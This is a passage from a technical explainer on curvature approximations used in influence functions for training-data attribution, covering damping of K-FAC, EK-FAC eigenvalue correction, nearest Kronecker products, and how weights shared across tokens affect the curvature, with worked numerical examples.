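A ⊗ S + λI = A ⊗ S + λ(I ⊗ I).

This is a sum of two Kronecker products, so the rule for inverting a single product no longer applies.

The eigenvalues show why the sum usually isn't a Kronecker product itself. If x is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue α, and y is an eigenvector of S with eigenvalue σ, then

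(A ⊗ S)(x ⊗ y) = Ax ⊗ Sy = ασ(x ⊗ y).

The eigenvalues of A ⊗ S are therefore all the products of an eigenvalue of A and an eigenvalue of S. In the example above, A and S both have eigenvalues 3 and 1, so A ⊗ S has eigenvalues 9, 3, 3 and 1. We can put these in a table with a row for each eigenvalue of A and a column for each eigenvalue of S. The two diagonals of such a table always have the same product, and here 9 × 1 = 3 × 3. Adding λ = 1 to each eigenvalue gives 10, 4, 4 and 2, but 10 × 2 isn't 4 × 4. So no Kronecker product of two small matrices has these eigenvalues and the same eigenvectors as A ⊗ S.

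In general, adding λ changes the difference between the two diagonal products by λ(α₁ − α₂)(σ₁ − σ₂). The damped matrix is therefore a Kronecker product only if all the eigenvalues of A are equal or all the eigenvalues of S are equal.

### Damping the factors

Martens and Grosse's practical solution is to damp A and S separately before inverting them:

(A + π√λ I) ⊗ (S + (√λ/π) I).

Here π is a positive scaling factor, not the number 3.14. The result is a single Kronecker product, so everything in the undamped calculation still works, including the shortcut that splits a score into two similarities. Expanding the product shows the cost:

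A ⊗ S + λ(I ⊗ I) + **π√λ (I ⊗ S) + (√λ/π)(A ⊗ I)**.

The two extra terms, in bold, can't be negative in any direction, so factored damping restrains the weights at least as much as adding λ does.

Martens and Grosse choose π to keep the extra terms small. The combined size of these terms is at most π√λ‖I ⊗ S‖ + (√λ/π)‖A ⊗ I‖, and this bound is lowest when π² = ‖A ⊗ I‖ / ‖I ⊗ S‖. If the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, measures size, this becomes

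π² = (tr A / M) / (tr S / P),

the average eigenvalue of A divided by the average eigenvalue of S. They found this one of the best and most robust choices.

In the example, both averages are 2, so π = 1. With λ = 1, factored damping adds 1 to every eigenvalue of both factors, so 3 and 1 become 4 and 2.

| Eigenvalue of A | Eigenvalue of S | Product | Product + λ | Factored damping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
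| 3 | 3 | 9 | 10 | 16 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The calculation divides the gradient by these numbers, so factored damping makes its components between 1.6 and 2 times smaller than λ alone would.

The discrepancy can be much larger when one eigenvalue is big and the other is tiny. With α = 100, σ = 0.0001, λ = 0.01 and π = 1, the exact damped eigenvalue is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, but factored damping gives 100.1 × 0.1001, or about 10. Factored damping therefore shrinks the gradient about 500 times too much along a direction that combines a very common input pattern with a change in the pre-activations that barely affects the predictions.

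The extra terms in factored damping penalise a weight change V in two ways. A ⊗ I adds the average of ‖Va‖², the squared change in the pre-activations, even when that change doesn't affect the output. I ⊗ S adds the average of ‖Vᵀg‖², the squared change in the gradient that the layer passes back to its inputs. The proximal Bregman response function includes neither penalty, so factored damping estimates the response to a somewhat different objective.

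This may not matter in training. Martens and Grosse report that factored damping often worked better than the exact version, for reasons they call "somewhat mysterious". They suggest that regularising two estimated matrices separately before inverting their product may be more robust. But their optimiser also rescaled every update using the exact Fisher matrix and adjusted the damping strength as training went on. Rescaling can correct an update that is too short, but it can't restore the relative sizes of different directions, which determine how influence scores rank training examples.

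Damping more strongly than λ alone may still help. *A Kronecker-factored approximate Fisher matrix for convolution layers* (2016) notes that extra damping can limit the harm from directions whose curvature K-FAC wrongly estimates as low. The inverse would otherwise magnify the gradient in those directions. But *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* found that influence scores predicted retraining less well without the low-curvature directions, so suppressing them indiscriminately also does harm.

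### Damping the eigenvalues exactly

For a single layer's block, there is no need to accept the extra terms. Diagonalise the two factors:

A = Q_A Λ_A Q_Aᵀ and S = Q_S Λ_S Q_Sᵀ.

The columns of Q_A and Q_S are eigenvectors of length 1, and Λ_A and Λ_S are diagonal matrices of eigenvalues. The mixed-product rule then gives

A ⊗ S = (Q_A ⊗ Q_S)(Λ_A ⊗ Λ_S)(Q_A ⊗ Q_S)ᵀ.

The matrix Q_A ⊗ Q_S is orthogonal, meaning that its transpose is its inverse, so λI has the same form with λI in the middle. Adding the two expressions leaves the eigenvectors alone and adds λ to every product of eigenvalues:

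(A ⊗ S + λI)⁻¹ = (Q_A ⊗ Q_S)(Λ_A ⊗ Λ_S + λI)⁻¹(Q_A ⊗ Q_S)ᵀ.

The middle matrix is diagonal, so inverting it only means dividing. Applied to a gradient V, the calculation has three steps:

1. Rotate the gradient into the eigenvectors' coordinates: Ṽ = Q_SᵀVQ_A.
2. Divide each entry Ṽᵢⱼ by σᵢαⱼ + λ, where σᵢ and αⱼ are eigenvalues of S and A.
3. Rotate back: multiply by Q_S on the left and Q_Aᵀ on the right.

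In one formula, with ⊘ for entry-by-entry division,

**(A ⊗ S + λI)⁻¹ vec(V) = vec(Q_S[(Q_SᵀVQ_A) ⊘ (eigenvalues + λ)]Q_Aᵀ).**

In the example, S is already diagonal, so Q_S = I. The eigenvectors of A are (1, 1) and (1, −1), each divided by √2. With λ = 1, the calculation is

```
rotate:        (3/√2) × | 1   1 |
                        | 1  -1 |

divide by      | 10  4 |   to get   (3/√2) × | 1/10   1/4 |
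               |  4  2 |                     | 1/4   -1/2 |

rotate back:   |  0.525  -0.225 |
               | -0.375   1.125 |
```

We can check a result U without building the large matrix by computing SUA + λU, which should equal V. Here, both are 3I. Factored damping gives (0.281, −0.094) and (−0.188, 0.563) for the two rows of U, about half the exact values.

The exact method uses four matrix multiplications instead of two, so a product in the GPT-2 layer takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁰ operations. Finding the eigenvectors takes longer than inverting the factors, but it happens only once. The method never inverts A or S on its own, so a zero eigenvalue in either is not a problem as long as λ is positive. Changing λ affects only the division step, so comparing several values takes little extra computation. A weight-decay penalty of (η/2)‖θ‖² in the training loss has Hessian ηI, so it adds η to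 λ.

Exact damping rules out the shortcut for scoring examples. It adds λ to each product of an eigenvalue of A and an eigenvalue of S, so the inverse no longer factors into one term for A and one for S. A layer's contribution is therefore no longer the product of a similarity between inputs and a similarity between gradients.

Martens and Grosse gave the exact formula in an appendix, as a special case of a method for inverting the sum of two Kronecker products. They preferred factored damping partly because they had no efficient way to apply exact damping to the version of K-FAC that links adjacent layers. Influence functions use the block-diagonal version, so this difficulty doesn't arise. EK-FAC uses the same rotations and replaces only the products σᵢαⱼ with measured eigenvalues.

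### Misplaced transposes in a published formula

Anyone implementing the method from Grosse and colleagues' 2023 paper should check the transposes. Their equation 19 writes the approximation as (Q_A ⊗ Q_S)Λ(Q_A ⊗ Q_S)ᵀ, which means that the eigenvectors are the columns of Q_A and Q_S. Equation 20, which defines the measured eigenvalues, then multiplies the pseudo-gradient by Q_A ⊗ Q_S where it should use the transpose. The second line of equation 21 has the same problem:

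- printed: Q_Sᵀ[(Q_SVQ_Aᵀ) ⊘ (eigenvalues + λ)]Q_A
- consistent with equation 19: Q_S[(Q_SᵀVQ_A) ⊘ (eigenvalues + λ)]Q_Aᵀ.

The printed version would be correct if the eigenvectors were the rows. It is probably a notation slip, since the first line of equation 21 is right. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* prints the consistent version, which is also correct in code that uses the standard NumPy and PyTorch routines, because they return eigenvectors as columns.

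A quick test can miss the mistake. In the example, the matrix Q_A with columns (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 is symmetric, so transposing it changes nothing and both formulas give the right answer. But the sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, and software may return (−1, 1)/√2 as the second column. Without damping, the consistent formula still gives rows (2/3, −1/3) and (−1, 2), but the printed formula gives (2/3, 1/3) and (1, 2), because it in effect changes the off-diagonal entries of A from 1 to −1. Checking that SUA + λU equals V for randomly chosen A, S and V would expose the error.

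## What does correcting the eigenvalues fix?

K-FAC assumes that the curvature along each eigenvector of A ⊗ S is the product of an eigenvalue of A and an eigenvalue of S. EK-FAC, which George and colleagues introduced, keeps the eigenvectors but measures the curvature along each one. This can correct very large errors in the damped inverse, but only where K-FAC's eigenvectors are already accurate.

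### Measuring the curvature along each eigenvector

Let xⱼ be an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue αⱼ, and let yᵢ be an eigenvector of S with eigenvalue σᵢ. One example's pseudo-gradient a ⊗ g has the component (xⱼᵀa)(yᵢᵀg) along the eigenvector xⱼ ⊗ yᵢ. EK-FAC squares this component and averages it over the data:

**Λᵢⱼ = E[(xⱼᵀa)² (yᵢᵀg)²].**

K-FAC's eigenvalue is the product of two separate averages, αⱼσᵢ = E[(xⱼᵀa)²] E[(yᵢᵀg)²]. The correction is therefore a covariance:

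Λᵢⱼ − αⱼσᵢ = Cov((xⱼᵀa)², (yᵢᵀg)²).

K-FAC's error within a layer consists of covariances between products of activations and products of gradients. EK-FAC recovers the covariances between squared activations and squared gradients, measured along the eigenvectors, but omits the rest.

With the measured values on the diagonal of Λ, the approximation becomes

G_layer ≈ (Q_A ⊗ Q_S) Λ (Q_A ⊗ Q_S)ᵀ.

The correction adds MP numbers, one for each weight. In the GPT-2 layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 pre-activations, K-FAC derives all 2.4 million eigenvalues from 3,840 numbers, while EK-FAC measures each eigenvalue. This requires a second pass over the data, because the eigenvectors aren't known until A and S are complete. For each example, rotating a and g takes M² + P² multiplications, about as many as adding that example to A and S. The inverse takes the same three steps as before, with Λᵢⱼ + λ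 as the divisor instead of σᵢαⱼ + λ.

The measured eigenvalues no longer split into a factor for A and a factor for S, so some computational shortcuts no longer work. For example, the fastest scoring scheme that Sindlinger and colleagues tested corrects the two sides of each gradient separately while compressing it, so it works only with K-FAC. This restriction mattered little in their tests, where K-FAC and EK-FAC ranked training sentences almost identically.

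George and colleagues chose this basis because a diagonal matrix loses less information in it. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, they found that correlations between the gradients of 250 weights were far weaker in K-FAC's eigenbasis than in the original weight basis.

### The best diagonal for this basis

No other diagonal matrix in the same basis comes closer to the exact block. Write G for the layer's block, Q for Q_A ⊗ Q_S and D for any diagonal matrix. Q is orthogonal, and multiplying by an orthogonal matrix doesn't change the Frobenius norm, so

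‖G − QDQᵀ‖² = ‖QᵀGQ − D‖² = Σᵢ ((QᵀGQ)ᵢᵢ − Dᵢᵢ)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (QᵀGQ)ᵢⱼ².

D appears only in the first sum, which is zero when each Dᵢᵢ equals (QᵀGQ)ᵢᵢ. G is the average outer product of pseudo-gradients, so (QᵀGQ)ᵢᵢ is the mean square of the pseudo-gradient's component along the i-th eigenvector, which EK-FAC measures.

K-FAC uses the same Q with a different diagonal, so EK-FAC's Frobenius-norm distance from the exact block is never larger than K-FAC's. The distances are equal only if every product of eigenvalues in K-FAC is correct.

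The second sum is the error that EK-FAC can't remove. *DyKAF* (2025) notes in a proof that rotation doesn't change the total of a matrix's squared entries. The remaining error is therefore smaller when a basis puts more of that total on the diagonal.

A and S determine the basis uniquely, up to signs, only if neither has a repeated eigenvalue. Otherwise, the result can depend on which eigenvectors the software returns. For the earlier unit with one input of 1 or −1 and a bias, the exact block has rows (5, −4) and (−4, 5), and A is the identity matrix, so any two perpendicular directions are eigenvectors of A. If the software returns (1, 0) and (0, 1), both measured eigenvalues are 5 and EK-FAC changes nothing. If it returns (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, the measured eigenvalues are 1 and 9, and the result is exact. Estimated factors rarely have exactly equal eigenvalues, but when two are close,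 sampling noise can determine which eigenvectors EK-FAC uses.

### One example it repairs and one it doesn't

In the two-input layer where each input switched on a different unit, the exact block was diag(2, 0, 0, 2) and K-FAC gave diag(1, 4, 0.25, 1). A and S are diagonal with distinct eigenvalues, so each eigenvector corresponds to a single weight. For W₂₁, a₁ and g₂ are never nonzero on the same input, so the measured eigenvalue is the exact 0 instead of K-FAC's 4. The other three measured eigenvalues are also exact.

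With damping λ = 0.1, the exact inverse multiplies a gradient along the unit direction (0, 1, 0, 0) by 1/0.1 = 10. EK-FAC also multiplies it by 10, but K-FAC multiplies it by 1/4.1 ≈ 0.24. For the new training example from earlier, EK-FAC therefore predicts the correct change of −20 in W₂₁, while K-FAC predicts −0.5.

The correction changes nothing in the other example, where K-FAC gave diag(16, 4, 4, 1). The exact block had the same diagonal, plus off-diagonal entries of 4 linking W₁₁ with W₂₂ and W₂₁ with W₁₂. Both inputs have a₁² = 4 and a₂² = 1, and constants have zero covariance with anything, so every correction is zero. EK-FAC's inverse therefore multiplies a gradient along (0, 1, −1, 0)/√2 by 0.24, just as K-FAC's does, while the exact inverse multiplies it by 10.

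The cause is the shape of the exact eigenvectors. Every eigenvector that K-FAC can use is a Kronecker product x ⊗ y, which becomes the outer product yxᵀ when arranged as a weight matrix. The exact eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues are (4, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0). As weight matrices they are

```
| 4  0 |      | 0  1 |
| 0  1 |      | 1  0 |
```

Neither is an outer product, because the rows of an outer product are all multiples of one vector. No set of eigenvalues in any Kronecker-factored basis can therefore reproduce this block. Hong and colleagues describe this limitation by saying that EK-FAC rescales the coordinates without rotating them. Even so, wrong eigenvalues account for 35% to 70% of K-FAC's total approximation error in their small networks.

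### Why a closer matrix can have a worse inverse

The optimality proof is about approximating G, but influence functions use its inverse. George and colleagues warn in a footnote that a better approximation of G doesn't guarantee a better product of the inverse with a gradient. The inverse is far more sensitive to errors in small eigenvalues, while the Frobenius norm weights errors in all eigenvalues equally. For example, mistaking an eigenvalue of 100 for 101 adds as much to the squared error as mistaking 0 for 1. With damping λ = 0.1, the first mistake changes the inverse by about 1% and the second makes it 11 times too small.

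A small change to the second example makes EK-FAC's inverse worse than K-FAC's. Suppose we add to the training set an equal number of inputs for which the layer's activations and gradients are all zero. These inputs halve the exact block, but they halve both A and S, so K-FAC's block shrinks to a quarter of its former size. EK-FAC corrects this and gives diag(8, 2, 2, 0.5), while K-FAC gives diag(4, 1, 1, 0.25).

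| | K-FAC | EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius error of the matrix | 5.8 | 4.0 |
| Frobenius error of the inverse, λ = 0.1 | 11.7 | 12.7 |
| Inverse along (0, 1, −1, 0)/√2 (exact: 10) | 0.91 | 0.48 |

K-FAC makes two errors that partly cancel. Dropping the off-diagonal entries makes the inverse too small along these eigenvectors, and underestimating the curvature makes it larger. EK-FAC corrects only the underestimated curvature.

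The first error always has the same sign. For any unit vector e and any matrix M whose eigenvalues are all positive, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

eᵀM⁻¹e ≥ 1 / (eᵀMe).

If M is the damped exact block and e is one of K-FAC's eigenvectors, the right-hand side is EK-FAC's inverse along e. So, apart from sampling error, EK-FAC never overstates how far the weights can move along these eigenvectors, but it may badly understate it. K-FAC can do either.

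### The nearest Kronecker product

EK-FAC accepts the eigenvectors of A and S as they are. Another approach is to drop A and S and look for the two matrices R and T whose Kronecker product is closest to the exact block:

minimise ‖E[aaᵀ ⊗ ggᵀ] − R ⊗ T‖ over all R and T.

Koroko, Anciaux-Sedrakian and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Approximations of the Fisher Matrix in Neural Networks*, applied this to neural networks, using a rearrangement that Van Loan and Pitsianis published in 1993. The block consists of M² smaller blocks, each with P² entries. Writing each small block as one row gives a matrix with M² rows and P² columns. In a Kronecker product R ⊗ T, every small block is a multiple of T, so every row of the rearranged matrix is a multiple of vec(T), and the matrix is the outer product of vec(R) and vec(T). The rearrangement only moves entries, so it doesn't change the Frobenius error.

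The problem is now to find the outer product nearest to a given matrix. The singular value decomposition solves it by writing the matrix as a sum of outer products, ordered from largest to smallest by their singular values. The first term gives the nearest single Kronecker product, and the first two give the nearest sum of two Kronecker products. The error is the square root of the sum of the squares of the omitted singular values.

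Neither the block nor its rearrangement has to be stored. Koroko and colleagues alternate between two weighted averages, rescaling as they go:

- R ← E[(gᵀTg) aaᵀ]
- T ← E[(aᵀRa) ggᵀ].

K-FAC weights every example equally in both averages. Here, an example's activations get more weight when its gradient is large, and its gradient gets more weight when its activations are large.

The result takes as much storage as A and S and is just as easy to invert, but estimating it takes more work. Koroko and colleagues count 2k times as many operations for k iterations as for estimating A and S, and k was in the tens. They still estimate that the total computation is of the same order of magnitude as K-FAC's, because their batches held at most 1,024 examples and inverting the factors takes much of the time in training. An influence calculation averages over far more data and inverts only once, so the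 iterations would make up a larger share of the computation. Each iteration would also need the activations and gradients again, either from storage or from another pass.

A single iteration may be enough. In *A New Perspective on Shampoo's Preconditioner*, Morwani, Shapira and colleagues (2024) started from the identity matrix, which weights each example by ‖g‖² in the first average and by ‖a‖² in the second. Across several datasets and architectures, one iteration gave a result very close to the best Kronecker product, as measured by cosine similarity. Cosine similarity ignores overall scale, but scale matters with damping, so an influence calculation would have to set it separately, for instance by matching the trace of the exact block.

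The rearranged blocks have singular values 2 and 2 in the first example, and 17 and 8 in the second.

| Approximation | Error, first example | Error, second example |
|---|---|---|
| K-FAC | 4.25 | 8 |
| EK-FAC | 0 | 8 |
| Nearest Kronecker product | 2 | 8 |
| Nearest sum of two | 0 | 0 |

In the second example, K-FAC's A ⊗ S is already the nearest Kronecker product, so searching for the nearest one doesn't improve the approximation. In the first, the singular values are tied, so several products are equally close. One is the identity matrix, for which the inverse along (0, 1, 0, 0) is 0.91, still far from 10.

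But the nearest Kronecker product can be closer than EK-FAC. The unit with one input and a bias has only one pre-activation, so its block is the Kronecker product of itself and the number 1. The nearest Kronecker product is exact here, while EK-FAC may miss the off-diagonal entries. The two methods can also be combined. The optimality proof holds for any orthogonal Q, so measuring eigenvalues in the eigenbasis of R ⊗ T gives a result at least as close as R ⊗ T itself.

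Koroko and colleagues compared their approximations with the exact block for one layer in each of three autoencoders. Their approximations had lower errors than K-FAC throughout training, and sums of two Kronecker products were more accurate than single products. On MNIST digits, K-FAC's relative error peaked at about 6.5, whereas a matrix of zeros would have an error of 1. The nearest single product was a better approximation than K-FAC but trained the networks no faster. The sums of two products did train them faster. The experiments didn't include EK-FAC.

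### Why sums are harder to invert

The sum of two products is exact in both examples only because each has two training inputs, and the exact block is itself a sum of one Kronecker product per input. In the second example,

exact = diag(4, 1) ⊗ diag(4, 1) + X ⊗ X, where X has rows (0, 2) and (2, 0).

As with damping, the rule for inverting a single Kronecker product doesn't apply to a sum. Koroko and colleagues use the method from Martens and Grosse's appendix. For a sum R ⊗ T + C ⊗ D, it finds a matrix K_A that turns R into the identity and C into a diagonal matrix with entries cⱼ:

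K_AᵀRK_A = I and K_AᵀCK_A = diag(c).

A second matrix, K_S, does the same for T and D, with diagonal entries dᵢ. The inverse applied to a gradient V is then

K_S[(K_SᵀVK_A) ⊘ (1 + dᵢcⱼ)]K_Aᵀ.

This has the same form as EK-FAC's calculation and takes a similar amount of work, but it requires R and T to be invertible. It also can't include damping exactly, because adding λ(I ⊗ I) makes a third term, and a K_A that diagonalises both R and C generally won't also diagonalise the identity. In the second example, c and d are both (1, −1), so two of the four divisors 1 + dᵢcⱼ are zero and the undamped formula fails. λ can't simply be added to the divisors.

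A sum of two can also have negative eigenvalues, even though the exact block never does. Suppose that a layer with three inputs and three pre-activations has a diagonal block, with these curvatures for its nine weights:

```
exact:   | 2  1  0 |      nearest sum of two:   |  1.85  1.21  -0.15 |
         | 1  2  1 |                            |  1.21  1.71   1.21 |
         | 0  1  2 |                            | -0.15  1.21   1.85 |
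```

For the two corner weights with zero curvature, adding λ = 0.1 gives about −0.05, so the inverse is about −22 instead of 10. This reverses the sign of those weights' contribution to every influence score. This can't happen with EK-FAC, because its eigenvalues are averages of squares. EK-FAC would be exact here if A and S were diagonal with distinct eigenvalues.

### Correcting the directions as well

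In *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) keep only the EK-FAC eigenvectors with the largest measured eigenvalues. They then adjust the directions within this smaller space using principal component analysis of the training gradients, which accounts for correlations that EK-FAC ignores. This improves their choice of which parts of a gradient to store, but the inverse still comes from EK-FAC.

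An iterative solver can remove the error from the inverse. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* notes that more computation alone doesn't make EK-FAC's answer more accurate. Its method, ASTRA, instead uses EK-FAC to speed up an iterative solver like LiSSA. With Ĝ for EK-FAC's matrix, ∇f for the query gradient and a step size of 1, each step is

u ← u − (Ĝ + λI)⁻¹[(G + λI)u − ∇f].

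If u starts at 0, the first step gives EK-FAC's answer. The bracket then measures how far u is from solving the exact problem, and later steps reduce it. In practice, each step estimates G from a small batch.

In the second example, with the exact G, each ASTRA step multiplies the error along (0, 1, −1, 0) by 1 − 0.1/4.1, or about 0.976. The estimate starts at EK-FAC's 0.24 and comes within 1% of 10 after about 190 steps. LiSSA's step size depends on the largest damped eigenvalue, 17.1, so it needs about 790 steps. Because its products with G use the whole network, ASTRA also includes the blocks between layers, which EK-FAC sets to zero. But like LiSSA, it has to repeat its steps for every query.

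## What changes when the same weights are used at every token?

The K-FAC and EK-FAC formulas so far assume that a layer uses its weights once per example. A transformer applies the same weights to every token in a sequence, so a layer's gradient is a sum of Kronecker products, one for each token. Correlations between tokens can change the curvature by a factor as large as the sequence length.

### A sum over positions

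Let a_t be the layer's input activations at position t, s_t = Wa_t the pre-activations, and g_t the gradient of the loss with respect to s_t. Changing W changes the pre-activations at all T positions, so their contributions to the gradient add up:

**vec(Σ g_t a_tᵀ) = Σ a_t ⊗ g_t.**

Convolutional and recurrent networks have gradients of the same form. A convolutional network slides a small filter across an image, so t is a location and a_t holds the patch around it. A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time, so t is a time step.

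The sum usually isn't a single Kronecker product. Suppose there are two tokens, with a₁ = g₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = g₂ = (0, 1). The gradient matrix is then the identity, whose rows aren't multiples of one vector.

The outer product of the gradient with itself is a double sum over positions t and u:

Σ_t Σ_u a_t a_uᵀ ⊗ g_t g_uᵀ.

T of these T² terms pair a position with itself, and the other T(T − 1) are cross terms between different positions. A sequence of 512 tokens has 261,632 cross terms.

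### Between T and T²

Grosse and colleagues work out two extreme cases for the sum of the T terms x_t = a_t ⊗ g_t. If the terms are independent and identically distributed with mean zero, the cross terms average to zero and the second moment of the sum is T E[xxᵀ]. If the terms are all identical, the sum is Tx and its second moment is T² E[xxᵀ]. For T = 512, the second moment is 512 times as large when the terms are identical as when they are independent.

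In either case, one could fit ordinary K-FAC to individual tokens and multiply by the right constant. But real sequences lie somewhere between these cases, and where they lie depends on the direction in parameter space. Grosse and colleagues suggest that directions related to grammatical roles might be largely independent from token to token, while directions related to the topic of a text would be correlated over long distances.

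Suppose the component of x_t along some direction has mean zero, mean square v at every position, and correlation ρ between any two positions. The mean square of the sum is then

vT[1 + (T − 1)ρ].

With 512 tokens, a correlation of only 0.01 makes the curvature about six times larger than independence would.

If two directions have the same curvature per token, but one has ρ = 0 and the other has ρ = 1, their true curvatures differ by a factor of 512. Multiplying the per-token curvature by any single factor gives both directions the same estimate. If damping is negligible, multiplying by T makes the predicted movement along the correlated direction 512 times too large, while multiplying by T² makes the predicted movement along the uncorrelated direction 512 times too small.

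### Real tokens, sampled labels and a summed loss

A language model predicts the next token at every position. Pseudo-gradients use a label sampled from the model's prediction at each position, but the model's input is still the real training text. If the text is "The cat sat down", the label sampled after "The cat" might be "ran", but the model still makes its next prediction from "The cat sat".

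This mismatch is correct for G, which averages over the training inputs, though Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that it looks odd. Feeding the sampled words back into the model would instead give the Fisher matrix of the model as a distribution over whole texts.

The labels are independent once the text is fixed, so the gradients from different predictions are uncorrelated. The cross terms between positions arise instead because one prediction can depend on a layer's pre-activations at several positions. In a transformer, this happens through attention, the operation that moves information between tokens. No attention follows the multilayer perceptron (MLP) in the last block, so each prediction depends on that MLP's output at only one position, and the cross terms average to zero there but generally not in earlier blocks.

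The loss must also be the sum over tokens, although many programs report the average. The summed loss is the negative log-probability of all the labels together, so the average outer product of its gradients equals G. Dividing the loss by the number of tokens, T, divides its second derivatives by T but divides the outer product of its gradients by T². With 512 tokens, the outer product would be 512 times too small for the averaged loss. If sequences vary in length, the error varies too, and no single constant can correct it.

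### The convolutional version

*A Kronecker-factored approximate Fisher matrix for convolution layers* obtains a single Kronecker product by making three assumptions:

1. The activations are independent of the backpropagated gradients.
2. Gradients at different locations are uncorrelated.
3. The statistics of activations and gradients are the same across the image.

The first assumption turns the average of the double sum into

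Σ_t Σ_u E[a_t a_uᵀ] ⊗ E[g_t g_uᵀ].

The second removes every term with t ≠ u. Neighbouring patches of an image may be strongly correlated, but their gradient factor is now zero. The third makes E[g_t g_tᵀ] the same matrix Γ at every location, which leaves

**G_layer ≈ (Σ_t E[a_t a_tᵀ]) ⊗ Γ.**

This is T times the Kronecker product of two per-location averages, as in the case of independent terms.

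According to the paper, the third assumption is fairly harmless because using a convolution already means treating all locations alike. The second assumption described the networks in the paper's experiments quite well, though it sounds more severe.

The method estimates the first factor by adding up the outer products of the actual patches, because two other approaches caused problems. Computing the factor from correlations at each distance between locations could produce negative eigenvalues, which sometimes made training diverge. Ignoring the edges of the image gave very inaccurate results in higher layers, where the filters are about as large as their inputs.

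The factors don't grow with the number of locations. The second convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, applies 5 × 5 filters to 48 input channels at 729 locations and has 128 output channels. Each patch has 1,200 numbers, plus a 1 for the bias, so the factors are 1,201 × 1,201 and 128 × 128. The full block would have about 23.6 billion entries. (The paper prints 60.5 billion because it miscounts the weights.)

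### Expand and reduce

Eschenhagen and colleagues extend K-FAC to any linear layer with shared weights. They distinguish two settings according to where the positions come together. In the expand setting, the loss has a separate term for each position, as in a language model. In the reduce setting, the network combines the positions into one prediction, as in an image classifier that averages over locations. Each setting suggests its own approximation:

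- K-FAC-expand: E[(1/T) Σ a_t a_tᵀ] ⊗ E[Σ g_t g_tᵀ]
- K-FAC-reduce: E[āāᵀ] ⊗ E[ĝĝᵀ], where ā is the average of the a_t and ĝ is the sum of the g_t.

K-FAC-expand drops the cross terms and treats every position as a separate example. Dangel and colleagues implement this in code by flattening the positions into the batch. For convolutions, K-FAC-expand is the same as the 2016 method.

K-FAC-reduce keeps the cross terms but replaces Σ a_t ⊗ g_t with ā ⊗ ĝ. This replacement is exact if the gradient is the same at every position.

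Eschenhagen and colleagues prove that each variant is exact in its own setting for a deep linear network with squared error. The proof for K-FAC-reduce also requires the network to combine the positions with equal weights, as average pooling does. The proof for K-FAC-expand requires each prediction to depend on only one position, so it doesn't cover even a simple transformer with attention.

A layer with one weight w and a squared-error loss shows the difference. Let the inputs at two tokens be 3 and 1, so that s₁ = 3w and s₂ = w.

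| Predictions | Exact curvature | K-FAC-expand | K-FAC-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ and s₂ | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| The average of s₁ and s₂ | 4 | 2.5 | 4 |
| The same average, predicted at both tokens | 8 | 5 | 8 |

The third row simulates attention that weights both tokens equally. K-FAC-reduce is exact there because the gradients at the two positions are equal, even though the loss has a term for each token. Real attention weights tokens unequally, so neither variant would be exact.

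Eschenhagen and colleagues say that earlier work on transformers, including Grosse and colleagues', used a version of K-FAC-expand that is T times larger. They say this scaling may be better when predictions depend on several positions. In the third row it gives 10, which is closer to 8 than 5 is, but in the first row it gives 20 instead of 10. EK-FAC isn't affected, because multiplying A by a constant doesn't change its eigenvectors and EK-FAC measures the eigenvalues separately.

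K-FAC-reduce is faster than K-FAC-expand, taking 70% as long on a small GPT-2 implementation. The two trained a graph neural network and a vision transformer about equally well. But Eschenhagen and colleagues also used them to choose the strength of weight decay for an image classifier, a task that depends on the curvature estimate itself. K-FAC-expand gave better test likelihoods there, even though the classifier belongs to the reduce setting. So exactness for linear networks is a weak guide to which variant works better in a real network.

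### Measuring eigenvalues on whole sequences

Extensions of K-FAC to convolutional and recurrent networks added assumptions about how positions depend on each other. Grosse and colleagues found it unclear whether these assumptions are justified for transformers, so they used EK-FAC to avoid them. They fit A and S as if the tokens were independent, compute the eigenvectors, and then measure the eigenvalues on gradients summed over the whole sequence. With xⱼ and yᵢ again denoting eigenvectors of A and S, the measured eigenvalue is

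**Λᵢⱼ = E[(Σ_t (xⱼᵀa_t)(yᵢᵀg_t))²].**

This method sums the tokens' contributions before squaring, so the result includes the cross terms. Directions with strong positive correlations between tokens get larger eigenvalues, and no common rescaling is necessary. The one-weight layer has only one direction, so the method gives the exact curvature in all three rows. Code that squares each token's contribution before summing omits the cross terms and loses this benefit.

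The method still misses correlations between different eigenvectors. Grosse and colleagues warn that these could be significant if the patterns of correlation between tokens don't align with the eigenvectors. The method doesn't ensure that they align, because it computes the eigenvectors from A and S, which contain no cross terms between tokens.

Two tokens are enough to show the problem. Let the inputs be a₁ = (2, 0) and a₂ = (0, 1). The network makes one prediction, equal to twice the first pre-activation at the first token plus the second pre-activation at the second token. This is 4W₁₁ + W₂₂. With the weights in the order W₁₁, W₂₁, W₁₂, W₂₂, the matrices are

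```
exact = | 16  0  0  4 |      EK-FAC = | 16  0  0  0 |
        |  0  0  0  0 |               |  0  0  0  0 |
        |  0  0  0  0 |               |  0  0  0  0 |
        |  4  0  0  1 |               |  0  0  0  1 |
```

A and S are both diagonal, so each eigenvector corresponds to one weight and EK-FAC gets the whole diagonal right. It misses the off-diagonal entries of 4, which link a weight that matters at the first token to one that matters at the second.

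With damping λ = 0.1, the exact inverse multiplies a gradient along (1, 0, 0, −4) by 10, because a change in that direction leaves the prediction unchanged. EK-FAC's inverse multiplies the same gradient's W₁₁ component by 0.06 and its W₂₂ component by 0.91.

Fitting A and S over all tokens also gives the most weight to the most common kind of token. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* tested a correction on a captioning task where about 93% of the tokens in each sequence came from the image. It reweighted the tokens in both factors so that image and text counted equally, then removed the 200 internal features that the influence method ranked highest. Removing these features should damage the captions more if the ranking is better. The caption score fell by 91.3% with the ordinary factors but by only 77.8% with fully balanced ones, and partial balancing gave results in between. Correcting the imbalance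 therefore made attribution worse, at least on this test of features.

### The choice for diffusion models

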